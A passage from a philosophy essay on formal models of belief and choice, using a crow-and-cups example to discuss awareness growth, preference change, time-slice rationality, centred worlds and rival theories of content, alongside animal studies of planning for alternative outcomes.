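A defender of the rule could say that these changes have two stages. First you become aware of the surprise party, and your old ratios stay the same. Then you reconsider what you saw, and they change. This is possible, but it makes the rule hard to test, because any change in the ratios could belong to the second stage. We would need an independent way to tell when awareness growth ends and ordinary reasoning begins.

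It can also be unclear which possibilities are old. Suppose the crow has smelled food at the left cup and its credence in "left" is 0.87. It then realises that the keeper might have rubbed food on an empty cup to trick it. If this trick is a new possibility outside the old space, the crow can give it substantial credence and reduce its credences in the other two in proportion. But the food is on the right in every world with the trick. If the trick is one way for the food to be on the right, the crow has only split an old possibility, and its credence in "right" must stay at 0.13. The rule gives different results for the same discovery, depending on how we describe what the crow was thinking before. Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results in every case. She thinks we have to consider a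 person's attitudes towards propositions the person isn't yet aware of.

### Learning that looks like a change of taste

Preferences between acts change whenever relevant credences do, so a new preference may show only that a creature has learned something. Dever and Schiller give an example in *This Paper Might Change Your Mind*. James can choose between two gambles. The first gives him a peach if a coin lands heads and a plum if it lands tails. The second gives him a persimmon if a die lands six and a pomegranate otherwise. He values a peach at 4, a persimmon at 3, a pomegranate at 2 and a plum at 1, so the first gamble is worth 2.5 and the second about 2.17. After someone tells him that the peach is rotten, he prefers the second gamble.

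Learning that the peach is rotten reduces the value of the first gamble to −2, but it does not change how much James values either kind of peach. Dever and Schiller explain that his original value of 4 was an average. He valued a normal peach at 5 and a rotten one at −5, and his credence that this peach was rotten was 0.1.

They then consider a harder case, in which James hears only that the peach *might* be rotten. On their view, this rules out no worlds but can still reasonably change his mind. They propose that the remark divides the possibilities into two cells, one where the peach is normal and one where it is rotten, and that each cell has the value of a typical world in it. Suppose James's credence that the peach is rotten is 0.2. Before the remark, he considers only a typical peach, which is normal, so the first gamble is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. Afterwards he considers both kinds,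 so the peach is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 and the first gamble is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. This is less than the second gamble is worth, so the new question has changed his preference even though his credences are the same.

This is a plausible account of how attention affects choice, but it is less clear that James is rational at both times. If we value a coarse outcome by averaging over its finer versions, as Kim's rule requires, then the peach was worth only 3 to him all along, and the remark helped him correct a mistake. The remark may also be evidence that the peach is rotten, since people rarely give such warnings for no reason. With the original numbers, James should switch to the second gamble once his credence that the peach is rotten exceeds 1/6, and a warning could easily raise it from 0.1 to above that level.

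### Changes in basic preference

Basic preferences, which don't depend on credences, can change too. Suppose the crow has eaten, and the value of food falls from 10 to 4 while insects are still worth 3. The table gives the expected utility of lifting the left cup.

| | Before the scent (credence 0.6) | After the scent (credence 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Food worth 10 | 6 | 8.7 |
| Food worth 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

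If food is worth 4, the crow leaves for insects before the scent and lifts the left cup after it. An observer who sees only this change can't tell whether the crow has smelled food or become hungrier. The observer could find out by offering it a choice between the insects and a known 0.5 chance of food. If food is worth 10, the chance is worth 5 and the crow takes it, but if food is worth 4, the chance is worth only 2 and the crow takes the insects. A choice between certain food and certain insects wouldn't help, because the crow prefers food either way.

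In *Preference Change* (2015), Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues describe cases that they think standard decision theory can't represent, because it treats basic preferences as fixed. In one, a woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. She then eats a delicious soup, discovers that it contains turmeric, and comes to prefer soup with turmeric to fish. This involves awareness growth, since she had no opinion about turmeric before. But her basic preferences may not have changed. Perhaps she always cared about how food tastes, and has learned that soup can taste better than she thought.

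Their example of a smoker is more convincing. He enjoys smoking, but he also wants a healthy life without his friends nagging him. He decides the second matters more and quits, although he still craves cigarettes. After some months the craving turns into disgust. This seems to be a change in taste, since he hasn't learned anything new about cigarettes and the change didn't result from reasoning.

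To represent such changes, we have to remove rankings as well as add them. Cadilhac and colleagues follow Sven Ove Hansson, who in 1995 modelled preference change on the theory of belief revision. When a new preference conflicts with old ones, the creature gives up only as many of the old ones as it must to be consistent. The smoker first replaces his general preference for smoking with a conditional one, which applies only if he can smoke without losing his peaceful life. Later he replaces this with a general preference for not smoking.

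On Starr's theory of language, statements remove worlds and commands add preferences, so contradictory statements have a different effect from contradictory commands. If one keeper tells another that the food is on the left and then that it is on the right, no worlds remain. If he says "Lift the left cup!" and then "Don't lift it!", every world is still live, but the preferences conflict and there may be no good choice.

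Starr (2016), in *Expressing permission*, extends this to what people must and may do. A requirement ranks the worlds that comply with it above the others. A permission should allow someone to act without making it worse not to, so Starr represents it by keeping the original preferences and adding a second set in which the permitted act ranks higher. The hearer can then act on either set. The second set also includes any existing requirements, so a keeper who must wear gloves and may lift the cup may lift it only with gloves on. Information can also end a permission. If you may vote for Anderson or Brady and you have voted for Anderson, it doesn't follow that you may still vote for Brady.

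### Plans and later preferences

When a creature expects to learn something, it can plan what to do in each case. The table gives the expected utility of some of the crow's plans before it smells the cup.

| Plan | Food worth 10 | Food worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift left whatever it smells | 6 | 2.4 |
| Lift left if there is a scent, and right if not | 8.6 | 3.44 |
| Lift left if there is a scent, and leave if not | 6.54 | 3.3 |
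| Leave whatever it smells | 3 | 3 |

The second plan is the best in both columns. *Dynamic consistency* requires a creature to still prefer, after learning, the plan it preferred before. The crow meets this requirement. If the crow smells food, lifting the left cup is worth 8.7 or 3.5, which is better than leaving, and lifting the right cup is worth much less. If it smells nothing, lifting the right cup is best.

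The expected utility of a plan is the sum of its utility in each case, weighted by the credence in that case, so the crow maximises the total by planning the best act for each case separately. If it then conditionalises and its utilities stay the same, it will evaluate those acts the same way when the time comes. I. J. Good concluded in 1967 that a creature that learns and chooses this way never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts, since it can always ignore what it finds. Smelling the cup raises the crow's expected utility from 6 to 8.6 if food is worth 10, and from 3 to 3.44 if food is worth 4.

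A crow that doesn't conditionalise can break its own plans. Suppose food is worth 4 and the crow plans to lift the left cup if it smells food. When it does smell food, it raises its probability that the food is under that cup only to 0.7. Lifting the cup is then worth 2.8, so the crow leaves for the insects, even though it has learned only what its plan anticipated. Preferences that fit the Allais pattern can lead even someone who conditionalises to break her plans, because she may plan to take a small risk and then refuse it once she learns that the alternative is a certain gain.

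Creatures with such preferences can respond in two well-known ways. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will prefer later and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice, in which a chooser sticks to her original plan because it was the best one. Resolute choice avoids the losses but requires her to do something she now thinks is worse.

Dynamic consistency is a reasonable demand only if basic preferences stay the same. If the crow eats its fill after making its plan, so that it no longer values food above insects, it will leave even when it smells food, and we wouldn't call it irrational. When someone can foresee that her preferences will change, it is harder to say which preferences should count.

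Cadilhac and colleagues discuss a pair of cases from Spohn. In the first, a man wants an expensive holiday. He can book it now, or wait until the morning, when there is a 50 per cent chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. In the second, he is at a market and doesn't want to buy anything. He can refuse to listen to the sellers, or he can listen, with a 50 per cent chance that they will talk him into buying. The two decisions have the same structure, because in each the man can act on his present preference or allow it to change. Yet it seems sensible to wait before booking the holiday and to ignore the sellers at the market.

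The probabilities and the values of the outcomes are the same in both cases, so they can't explain this difference. Cadilhac and colleagues suggest that the man also prefers not to be impulsive. His excitement about the holiday is an impulse he may be better off without, whereas at the market the later preference would be the impulsive one. This seems right, and it means he has preferences about how he comes to want things as well as about what he ends up with.

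### Whether rationality applies only at a moment

Dynamic consistency and conditionalisation both appear to be requirements on how a creature's states at different times fit together. According to *time-slice rationality*, whose best-known defenders are Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, no such requirement is basic. On this view, a creature is rational if its beliefs and preferences at each moment are coherent and fit the evidence it has at that moment.

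The arguments for conditionalisation show only what the crow should plan before it smells the cup. Once it has smelled the cup, it has new credences, and a critic can ask why the old ones should constrain them. If a husband and wife needn't have the same credences, perhaps one individual needn't have matching credences at different times either.

A time-slice theorist still has to explain why conditionalising usually seems rational. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) describes the usual strategy of finding rules for a single moment that give the same results as the rules for change over time. For example, the rule could be that the crow's credences at any moment should be those its total evidence supports. Suppose its evidence before the scent supports a credence of 0.6 in "left", and its evidence afterwards, which includes the scent, supports 0.87. The crow then reaches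 the same credence as it would by conditionalising, without having to consult its earlier credences.

The two approaches differ when the crow forgets. Suppose it smells food, moves from 0.6 to 0.87 and then loses all memory of the scent. Under conditionalisation it can't return to 0.6, because it has learned nothing that counts against "left". On the time-slice view it should return to 0.6, because its remaining evidence supports that value. The time-slice view seems better here, because a crow that stayed confident without knowing why would be relying on something it could no longer assess.

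The time-slice view is less plausible if the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. Suppose 0.6 and 0.25 are both reasonable credences in "left", and a crow has the first at noon, the second a minute later and the first again a minute after that. On the time-slice view, the crow is rational at every moment. But with insects worth 3 and food worth 10, it would set off for the left cup, turn round to lift the right one and then turn back. Something seems wrong with this crow. A time-slice theorist can avoid this result by holding that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each proposition, but that is a strong claim, and many philosophers reject it.

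Abelard Podgorski raised a different objection in 2016. He argued that because reasoning takes time and we evaluate it as good or bad, there should be requirements on the whole process and not just on the states it passes through. Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing. He allows that there may be requirements on reasoning, but insists that they would be derivative. A pattern of reasoning would be rational only to the extent that it tends to help a person satisfy the requirements that apply at each moment.

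This reply depends on what those requirements are. If they included logical omniscience, the crow would already be irrational when it held separate beliefs about the lid and about whether the food matches it, and reasoning would repair that fault. On Hoek's weaker standard, the crow's beliefs meet the requirements both before and after it combines its questions. A time-slice theorist who accepts that standard needs another requirement to explain what the crow gains by reasoning, such as having answers to the questions that its present choice raises.

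## Where the model fails as an account of representation

In the model, two propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds are one proposition. This causes no problem for the crow's beliefs about lids and cups, but it makes mathematics very hard to represent. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so the infinitude of primes, Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 are all the same proposition, the set of all worlds. Every set of live worlds lies inside that set, so in the model the crow believes all three.

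False mathematical beliefs are just as difficult for the model. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power, but in 1966 two mathematicians found four that do, so the conjecture is true in no possible world. If Euler believed it, the model implies that his set of live worlds was empty and that he believed every proposition, including obvious falsehoods.

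Adding a question doesn't help with these cases. "Is 107 prime?" has the same correct answer in every world, so as a partition it has a single cell. "Is 109 prime?" has the same single cell, so in the model they are the same question.

### Ignorance of what sentences say

In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker replies that someone who doesn't know a theorem is ignorant about a sentence. The words could have meant something else, so it is contingent whether the sentence expresses a truth. Joe, for example, believes that his box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs but hasn't done the multiplication. On Stalnaker's view, Joe's live worlds include some where people use the numeral "156" for a different number, and in those worlds "13 × 12 = 156" is false. He rules them out when he does the multiplication, so we can say what he has learned without distinguishing between necessary truths.

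Hartry Field objected that Joe already knows too much about the language for the appeal to sentences to work. He knows what each digit means, how a digit's position affects its value and what "×" means. These facts entail that the sentence is true. If Joe's beliefs are closed under entailment, he must have ruled out the worlds in which it is false before doing any calculation. Stalnaker can answer that Joe keeps these pieces of knowledge in separate fragments, but then fragmentation provides most of the explanation, and the appeal to sentences adds little.

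Speakers of different languages also pose a problem. If a French mathematician and a Japanese one prove the same theorem, we would ordinarily say that they have discovered the same thing, but on this account one has learned about a French sentence and the other about a Japanese sentence.

Creatures without a language can make similar mistakes. Suppose the crow watches the keeper put two nuts under the left cup, then four under the right, then three more under the left. It remembers all this but lifts the right cup, because it hasn't added two and three. The crow's mistake can't be a failure to understand a sentence. Stalnaker could say that the crow doesn't know what one of its own internal states represents. That might be true, but it assumes that the crow has internal states that combine to represent a total, and the model contains no such states.

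### Two names for one planet

Names raise a similar problem. Ancient astronomers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were Venus. In 1970 lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a name stands for the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. If so, there is no world in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets. Yet astronomers had to discover by observation that they were the same.

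Stalnaker's approach works better here than it does for mathematics. An astronomer who is unsure has at least two kinds of live world.

| How people in the world use the names | What "Hesperus is Phosphorus" says there | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Both for Venus | Venus is Venus | True |
| "Hesperus" for Venus, "Phosphorus" for Mars | Venus is Mars | False |

The astronomer learns that his world is of the first kind. This proposition is true in the first kind of world and false in the second, and Stalnaker called it a *diagonal proposition* in *Assertion* (1978). The astronomer's other knowledge need not settle which kind of world he is in, so Field's objection doesn't arise.

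We can often avoid mentioning words. Suppose the crow trusts a keeper who comes in the morning in a red coat and avoids one who comes at dusk in a mask, but they are the same man. Some of the crow's live worlds contain two keepers, one for each time of day. These worlds are ordinary possibilities, and they explain why the crow behaves differently towards one person.

Many philosophers prefer to explain such cases by saying that the thinker has two mental words for one thing. Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, describes this view and gives a case against relying on it. Anna tells Cath about her poor eyesight. She thinks of Cath as the hospital doctor who knows about eyes, and she has no mental word for ophthalmologists. We can still correctly say that Anna believes Cath is an ophthalmologist, although Anna wouldn't put it like that. So a person can have a belief without having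 the matching mental word.

This is convincing about how we report beliefs, but it doesn't show that mental vocabulary has no effect on what people do. If Anna had to find Cath's office from a sign that said "Ophthalmology", she would be stuck, and we would want a theory of her mind to explain why.

### Beliefs about oneself

John Perry's 1979 paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* describes how he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that the sack was in his own trolley, so he stopped and dealt with it. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Even believing that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't have made him stop if he had forgotten that he was John Perry.

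David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, published in the same year, gives a purer case. Two gods live in one world, and each knows every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Each has only one live world, so on the original model he has nothing left to learn.

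Lewis's solution was to replace worlds with *centred worlds*, each consisting of a world plus a person and a time in it. Each god then has two live possibilities, which share a world but have different gods at the centre.

The crow can be in the same position about time. Suppose it knows that the keeper puts food under the left cup every morning and moves it to the right cup at noon, but it wakes from a nap without knowing whether noon has passed. Even if it knows everything about how the day goes, it still has two live possibilities, one centred on the morning and one on the afternoon. If its credence that it is now morning is 0.6, it should lift the left cup. The calculation is the same as before, but with centred worlds in place of worlds.

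The change causes trouble for learning. If the crow sees a clock at eleven and becomes certain that it is morning, conditionalisation can never lower that certainty, so at one o'clock the crow would still be sure it was morning. The crow needs a further rule for keeping track of time, because a centred proposition can become false even though nothing the crow knew about the world turns out to be wrong.

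Centres also complicate agreement. If Perry says "I'm making a mess" and you believe him, you don't come to share his belief, in Lewis's sense, because you don't think you are making a mess.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that Perry's case is not special. A person can fail to realise that he is the messy shopper just as he can fail to realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. They may be right that the two failures have much in common. But if we treated Perry's case the way we treat names, we would give him live worlds in which the man with the torn sack is someone other than him. To describe those worlds, we have to mark which person in them he takes himself to be, which is what a centre does.

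Stalnaker proposed in 1981 that Lewis's gods are ignorant of an ordinary proposition after all. There is another world just like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, and they don't know which of these worlds is actual. This explains their ignorance only if a god who learned which world was actual would then know where he lived, and he could work that out only if he already knew which god he was.

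### Sentences, maps and networks

A centred set of worlds still doesn't show what form a creature's beliefs take. The crow could have something like a sentence in its head, a map with a mark at the left cup, or a pattern of connections between neurons that sends it to the left. Any of these could give it the same live worlds, question and preferences.

In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue that much of thought has a form like that of language. They list six features that tend to occur together in a language of thought:

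- separate parts that can combine
- parts that stay the same when they change roles, as "Hob" does in "Hob chased Nob" and "Nob chased Hob"
- a structure in which a predicate applies to a subject
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- availability for many kinds of inference
- abstract content that isn't tied to one sense.

They find these features in adult perception, in infants and other animals, and in quick, automatic judgements, though they accept that minds use other formats too. For example, people can forget the colour of an object they have just seen but remember which way it was pointing. This suggests that visual memory stores colour and orientation separately, not as a single picture.

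Jerry Fodor argued that anyone who can think that Hob chased Nob can also think that Nob chased Hob. We would expect this if thoughts are made of parts like words. The model permits both beliefs, because each is a set of worlds, but it doesn't explain why a creature that can have one can have the other.

Elisabeth Camp showed in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that this argument doesn't establish a language of thought. Maps also have parts that combine by rules, so a creature that can map a tree north of a river can also map the river north of the tree. But maps differ from sentences because they represent by spatial arrangement, and moving one mark changes its relation to every other mark. Maps are also worse than sentences at some tasks, such as representing that there is food somewhere without putting it in a particular place.

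Whether a mind stores information as sentences or as a map can affect behaviour even when the live worlds are the same. Suppose the crow has hidden nuts at three points along a wall, with A to the left of B and B to the left of C. If it stores these two facts as sentences, it has to infer that A is to the left of C, whereas with a map it can read this off directly. Psychologists have trained people and monkeys on similar orderings, and both usually respond faster to pairs that are further apart, which fits a map or a line better than a chain of sentences.

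The model does not describe how a creature stores information. Stalnaker thought this was not a fault, because we can ask what information a creature has without asking how it stores it. This seems right when we want to know what the crow will do with a belief it can easily use, but not when we want to explain a failure to use information. Joe's unfinished multiplication and the crow's miscounted nuts depend on the operations each performs on stored information, so a theory of those failures has to describe how the information is stored. Kipper and colleagues' appeal to algorithms is a step in this direction.

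The form of a creature's thought may also limit which sets of live worlds it can have. A simple map has one mark for the food, so a crow using one would have to put the mark under one cup or the other. To represent both possibilities, it would need a second map or a symbol for uncertainty. This raises the question of whether animals represent alternatives at all.

### The forked tube

In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf introduced a simple test of this. An experimenter drops a reward into a vertical tube that forks into two exits. Observers can't tell which exit it will come out of, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to hold a hand under each.

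Redshaw and Suddendorf gave the test to children aged two to four and to a small group of great apes, including five orangutans. Seed and Dickerson's commentary on the study, *Future thinking*, reports that two-year-olds did not consistently cover both exits but most of the older children did. The apes performed much like the two-year-olds. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) reports that four-year-olds in this line of research cover both exits from the first trial onward. The elephants in that study, tested one at a time, also did about as well as two-year-olds.

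These early experiments involved very few apes. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, count 14 primates across three of their studies: five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Three of the chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without having seen anyone do it. All five then went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that the animals were physically able to cover both exits but hadn't understood that doing so would guarantee success.

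In an influential 2020 explanation of such results, Brian Leahy and Susan Carey argued that animals and very young children imagine a single outcome and treat it as a fact. An ape that imagines the grape coming out on the left puts a hand there and has no reason to put one on the right.

Their view also explains a finding about choices among three cups. One cup certainly contains a reward, and a second reward is in one of the other two. A subject that represents both possible locations of the second reward should always choose the first cup. But a subject that imagines the second reward in a particular cup will see two cups as certain, and should choose each about half the time. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024) reports that animals and young children choose a certain reward about as often as one with a probability of 0.5.

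In the model, such a creature's live worlds always fall in a single cell of its question, although the cell may change from one trial to the next. Suppose a crow of this kind imagines the food on the left in 60 per cent of trials. We can compare it with a crow whose credence in "left" is 0.6.

| Value of the insects | Crow with credence 0.6 in "left" | Crow that imagines one outcome |
|---|---|---|
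| 3 | Lifts the left cup | Lifts left in 60 per cent of trials, right in 40 per cent |
| 7 | Leaves for the insects | Lifts left in 60 per cent of trials, right in 40 per cent |

The crow that imagines one outcome always thinks it knows where the food is, so it never takes the insects unless they are worth at least as much as the food. A safe option of intermediate value is therefore a good way to distinguish it from a crow that imagines more than one outcome, but the forked tube doesn't offer such an option.

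### Other reasons for failing

Failure on the forked tube is weak evidence that a subject can't represent alternatives, because the subject could fail for other reasons. Seed and Dickerson mention that apes and two-year-olds have trouble predicting where food will come out of a bent tube, even when it has only one exit. They also describe an experiment by Sarah Beck and colleagues in which children laid out mats to catch a toy mouse running down a forked slide. Only a minority of three- to five-year-olds laid two mats, yet the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way, so they had some grasp of the alternative. TuranKucuk and Kibbe (2024) similarly argue that three-year-olds may struggle to plan for two outcomes rather than to represent them.

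*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* raises the possibility that young children struggle to prepare for any two outcomes at once, even when both will happen. In *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, Lambert and Osvath (2018) found that chimpanzees covered both exits in only 24.4 per cent of trials when the experimenter dropped rewards down two parallel tubes at the same time, and in 3.4 per cent when a single reward could come down either tube.

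The first figure shows that chimpanzees often fail to use two hands even when no uncertainty is involved. Redshaw and Suddendorf emphasise the gap between the two figures, and add that three chimpanzees who had learned to cover both exits reliably for two rewards did so in only 17 to 58 per cent of later trials with one reward. This is evidence that uncertainty made the task harder. However, using a second hand also gains less in the uncertain task. It gains a whole extra reward when there are two, but only half a reward on average when a single reward is equally likely to come out of either tube, because it raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. A chimpanzee that fully understood both tasks would therefore have less reason to use two hands in the uncertain one, though this alone may not explain a sevenfold difference.

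### Later studies of chimpanzees

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, had chimpanzees protect food instead of catching it. Fifteen chimpanzees each had two pieces of food in front of them on tilting platforms. A human competitor dropped a stone through a tube, and if it hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the food rolled away. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 49 per cent of trials when a straight tube was above one platform, and in 73 per cent when a forked tube was above both.

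Redshaw and Suddendorf doubt that holding both platforms shows an understanding of alternatives. The chimpanzees also held both in about half of the trials in which only one was under threat, so they often did it for no good reason. On the first trials, the difference between the two conditions was minimal (8 of 16 animals against 7 of 16 by their count, which has one more animal than the original paper's). And a chimpanzee might have wanted both pieces of food, and paid more attention to both when there was a tube exit over each. In reply, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, agree that no single test can settle the matter for subjects that don't speak.

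The best results so far come from Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*. They returned to catching a single reward, which removes the worry that the chimpanzees wanted two rewards. They used an upside-down U-shaped tube with its ends 60 centimetres apart, low enough for a chimpanzee to sit comfortably between them. In their first session of 18 trials, 11 of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends at least once. Four did so in at least half of the trials, and one did so in all 18. When the chimpanzees worked alone again after further sessions in pairs, eight covered both ends in at least half of the trials.

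Some chimpanzees readily use two hands when the apparatus suits them, so the design of the earlier apparatus probably contributed to the earlier failures. But Warren and colleagues point out that a chimpanzee might reach for the ends of the tube just because food comes out of them, without thinking about where this piece will go. A condition in which the chimpanzees could see that one side was blocked would help test this. Some also went back to covering one end, as the apes in the early experiments did. The chimpanzee with a perfect first session covered both ends in only half of the trials in its last session.

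Experiments with cups test a different part of the ability. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes earlier work in which chimpanzees searching for one piece of food kept access to two containers, but only if they hadn't seen where the food went. This is hard to explain if they had imagined the food in one container and taken that as fact. The chimpanzees in the 2024 study also passed a task in which they had to infer that food was in one cup because it wasn't in the other. An animal could pass this task by avoiding empty cups, so researchers also use four cups in two pairs, with a reward in each pair. Once an animal sees that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair is a better choice than either cup in the second pair. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025), one orangutan made both kinds of inference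 tested. When the experimenters added control trials in a second experiment, the apes' performance fell.

These tasks matter because having a set of live worlds involves more than having two outcomes in mind. If the crow's live worlds are split between "left" and "right" and it rules out "left", only "right" remains. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that animals may represent "maybe left" and "maybe right" without representing that it must be one or the other. They cite evidence that a rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, represents two possible futures in different parts of a rapid rhythm. An animal like this would do better than one that imagined a single outcome, but finding the left cup empty wouldn't make it certain of the right one.

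Some chimpanzees probably take more than one outcome into account, but it is much less clear that they link the outcomes in the way the model requires.

### Rival theories of content

The experiments do not settle how to describe the content of a belief once a creature has it. The main alternatives to sets of worlds all distinguish between propositions that are true in the same worlds.

According to theories of *structured propositions*, a proposition has parts arranged in a certain way, much as a sentence does. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem have different parts, so they are different propositions. But if the parts are the things we talk about, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express the same proposition, made up of Venus and the property of being bright. To distinguish what they express, a theory must take the parts to be ways of thinking about things, as Gottlob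 Frege did.

An account that gives beliefs structure also has to give them the right amount. It isn't obvious that believing "A or B" differs from believing "B or A", and it is even less obvious what structure to give a crow's belief that there is food on the left. In his chapter of *Unstructured Content*, edited by van Elswyk, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues, Hoek adds that structure is a poor guide to which inferences are easy. Anyone who thinks it is 8.30 pm also thinks it is evening, but no structural relation between the two sentences explains this.

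We can still model a belief as a set of worlds if we add *impossible worlds*, such as those where Chip's code is 107 but isn't prime. Euler's live worlds can then include some where no four fifth powers add up to another fifth power, and the astronomer's can include some where Hesperus isn't Phosphorus. But it is hard to say which impossible worlds to allow. If we allow them all, believing "A and B" no longer implies believing A, because "A and B" can be true in a world where A isn't. The word "and" then works differently in different worlds. Hoek notes that philosophers usually describe impossible worlds as collections of sentences, so this theory may differ less from structured propositions than it seems to.

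*Truthmaker* theories start from states, which are parts of the world rather than complete worlds. Let *l* be the state of the food being on the left and *r* the state of the lid being red. In the philosopher Kit Fine's version, a state makes a sentence true only if the whole state is relevant to the sentence. So *l* makes "the food is on the left" true, but the larger state that combines *l* and *r* doesn't, because the lid is irrelevant. The larger state does make "the food is on the left and the lid is red" true.

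Jago uses this to define belief. A person's total belief state is a set of states. She believes A if every state that makes A true is part of some state in the set and every state in the set has a part that makes A true. Suppose the crow's belief state contains only *l*. It believes that the food is on the left. It doesn't believe that either the food is on the left or the lid is red, because *r* would make that true and *r* isn't part of *l*. On the original model, the crow does believe this disjunction, which is true in all its live worlds.

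We could already block that inference by giving the crow a question that ignores the lid. Jago's theory also draws distinctions that no partition can draw. "The food is on the left" is true in the same worlds as "the food is on the left, and either it is on the left or the lid is red", but the larger state makes only the second sentence true. A crow that doesn't understand lids can therefore believe the first sentence without believing the second.

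On Jago's theory, anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". He contrasts this with Lewis's theory, which divides a person's beliefs into fragments. She can then believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", but she still believes disjunctions about matters she has never considered. Jago suggests applying his theory to each fragment separately, which would avoid both results. *Belief Revision Based on Information States* (Bozdağ 2025) also defines belief in terms of states, and attributes changes in belief to changes in a person's information, which may be inconsistent.

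One objection is that you needn't know what a babirusa is to believe that babirusas either are mammals or aren't. If a rational person believes every claim of this form, her beliefs cover every subject, and the inference from believing A to believing "A or B" is valid again. Jago answers that different states can be responsible for different beliefs of this form, so no single belief state has to cover every subject. This blocks the inference, but it also spreads a person's beliefs over many states, much as fragmentation does.

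| Theory | Two theorems | Hesperus and Phosphorus | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds | The same | Different only if we bring in how people use the names or how things appear | People believe every necessary truth |
| Structured propositions | Different | Different only if the parts are ways of thinking | No clear limit on how much structure to include |
| Impossible worlds | Different | Different | No clear limit on which worlds to include |
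| Truthmakers | Different if different states make them true | The same, if the state is Venus's being bright | Beliefs combine automatically, and we need a theory of states |

None of the three rivals solves the problem of the two gods without adding something like Lewis's centres. A god who believes every true structured proposition could still wonder which god he is.

### What we can attribute to the mind

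Some features of the model come from its notation, while others may be features of the creature itself. A reasonable test is whether a feature affects what the creature can do, and whether describing the creature another way would leave out that effect.

Some parts of the model, including complete worlds, don't correspond to anything in the mind being modelled. The worlds w₁ and w₂ differ only in the colour of the lid, and a crow that ignores lids doesn't represent that difference. We use worlds to specify what the cells of its question contain. The crow's belief in Fermat's Last Theorem is also a product of the notation, as are most of the other consequences that the model automatically counts among its beliefs. The exact utilities are too, since other numbers would fit its preferences equally well.

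The cells themselves are more likely to correspond to something in the crow's mind, because a crow that responds differently to red and blue lids must distinguish them somehow, whether with sentences, a map or a network. An order of preference also affects what the crow does, provided that it holds for choices the observer didn't use to infer it.

Whether the set of live possibilities is real depends on the creature. When food is hidden in one of two cups, a creature is treating the two locations as alternatives if it gives up the uncertain meal for a smaller safe one, and goes straight to the right-hand cup when it sees that the left-hand one is empty. If it only ever imagines the food in one cup at a time, a set containing both locations describes how its guesses vary from trial to trial, but doesn't correspond to anything in its mind at any given moment.
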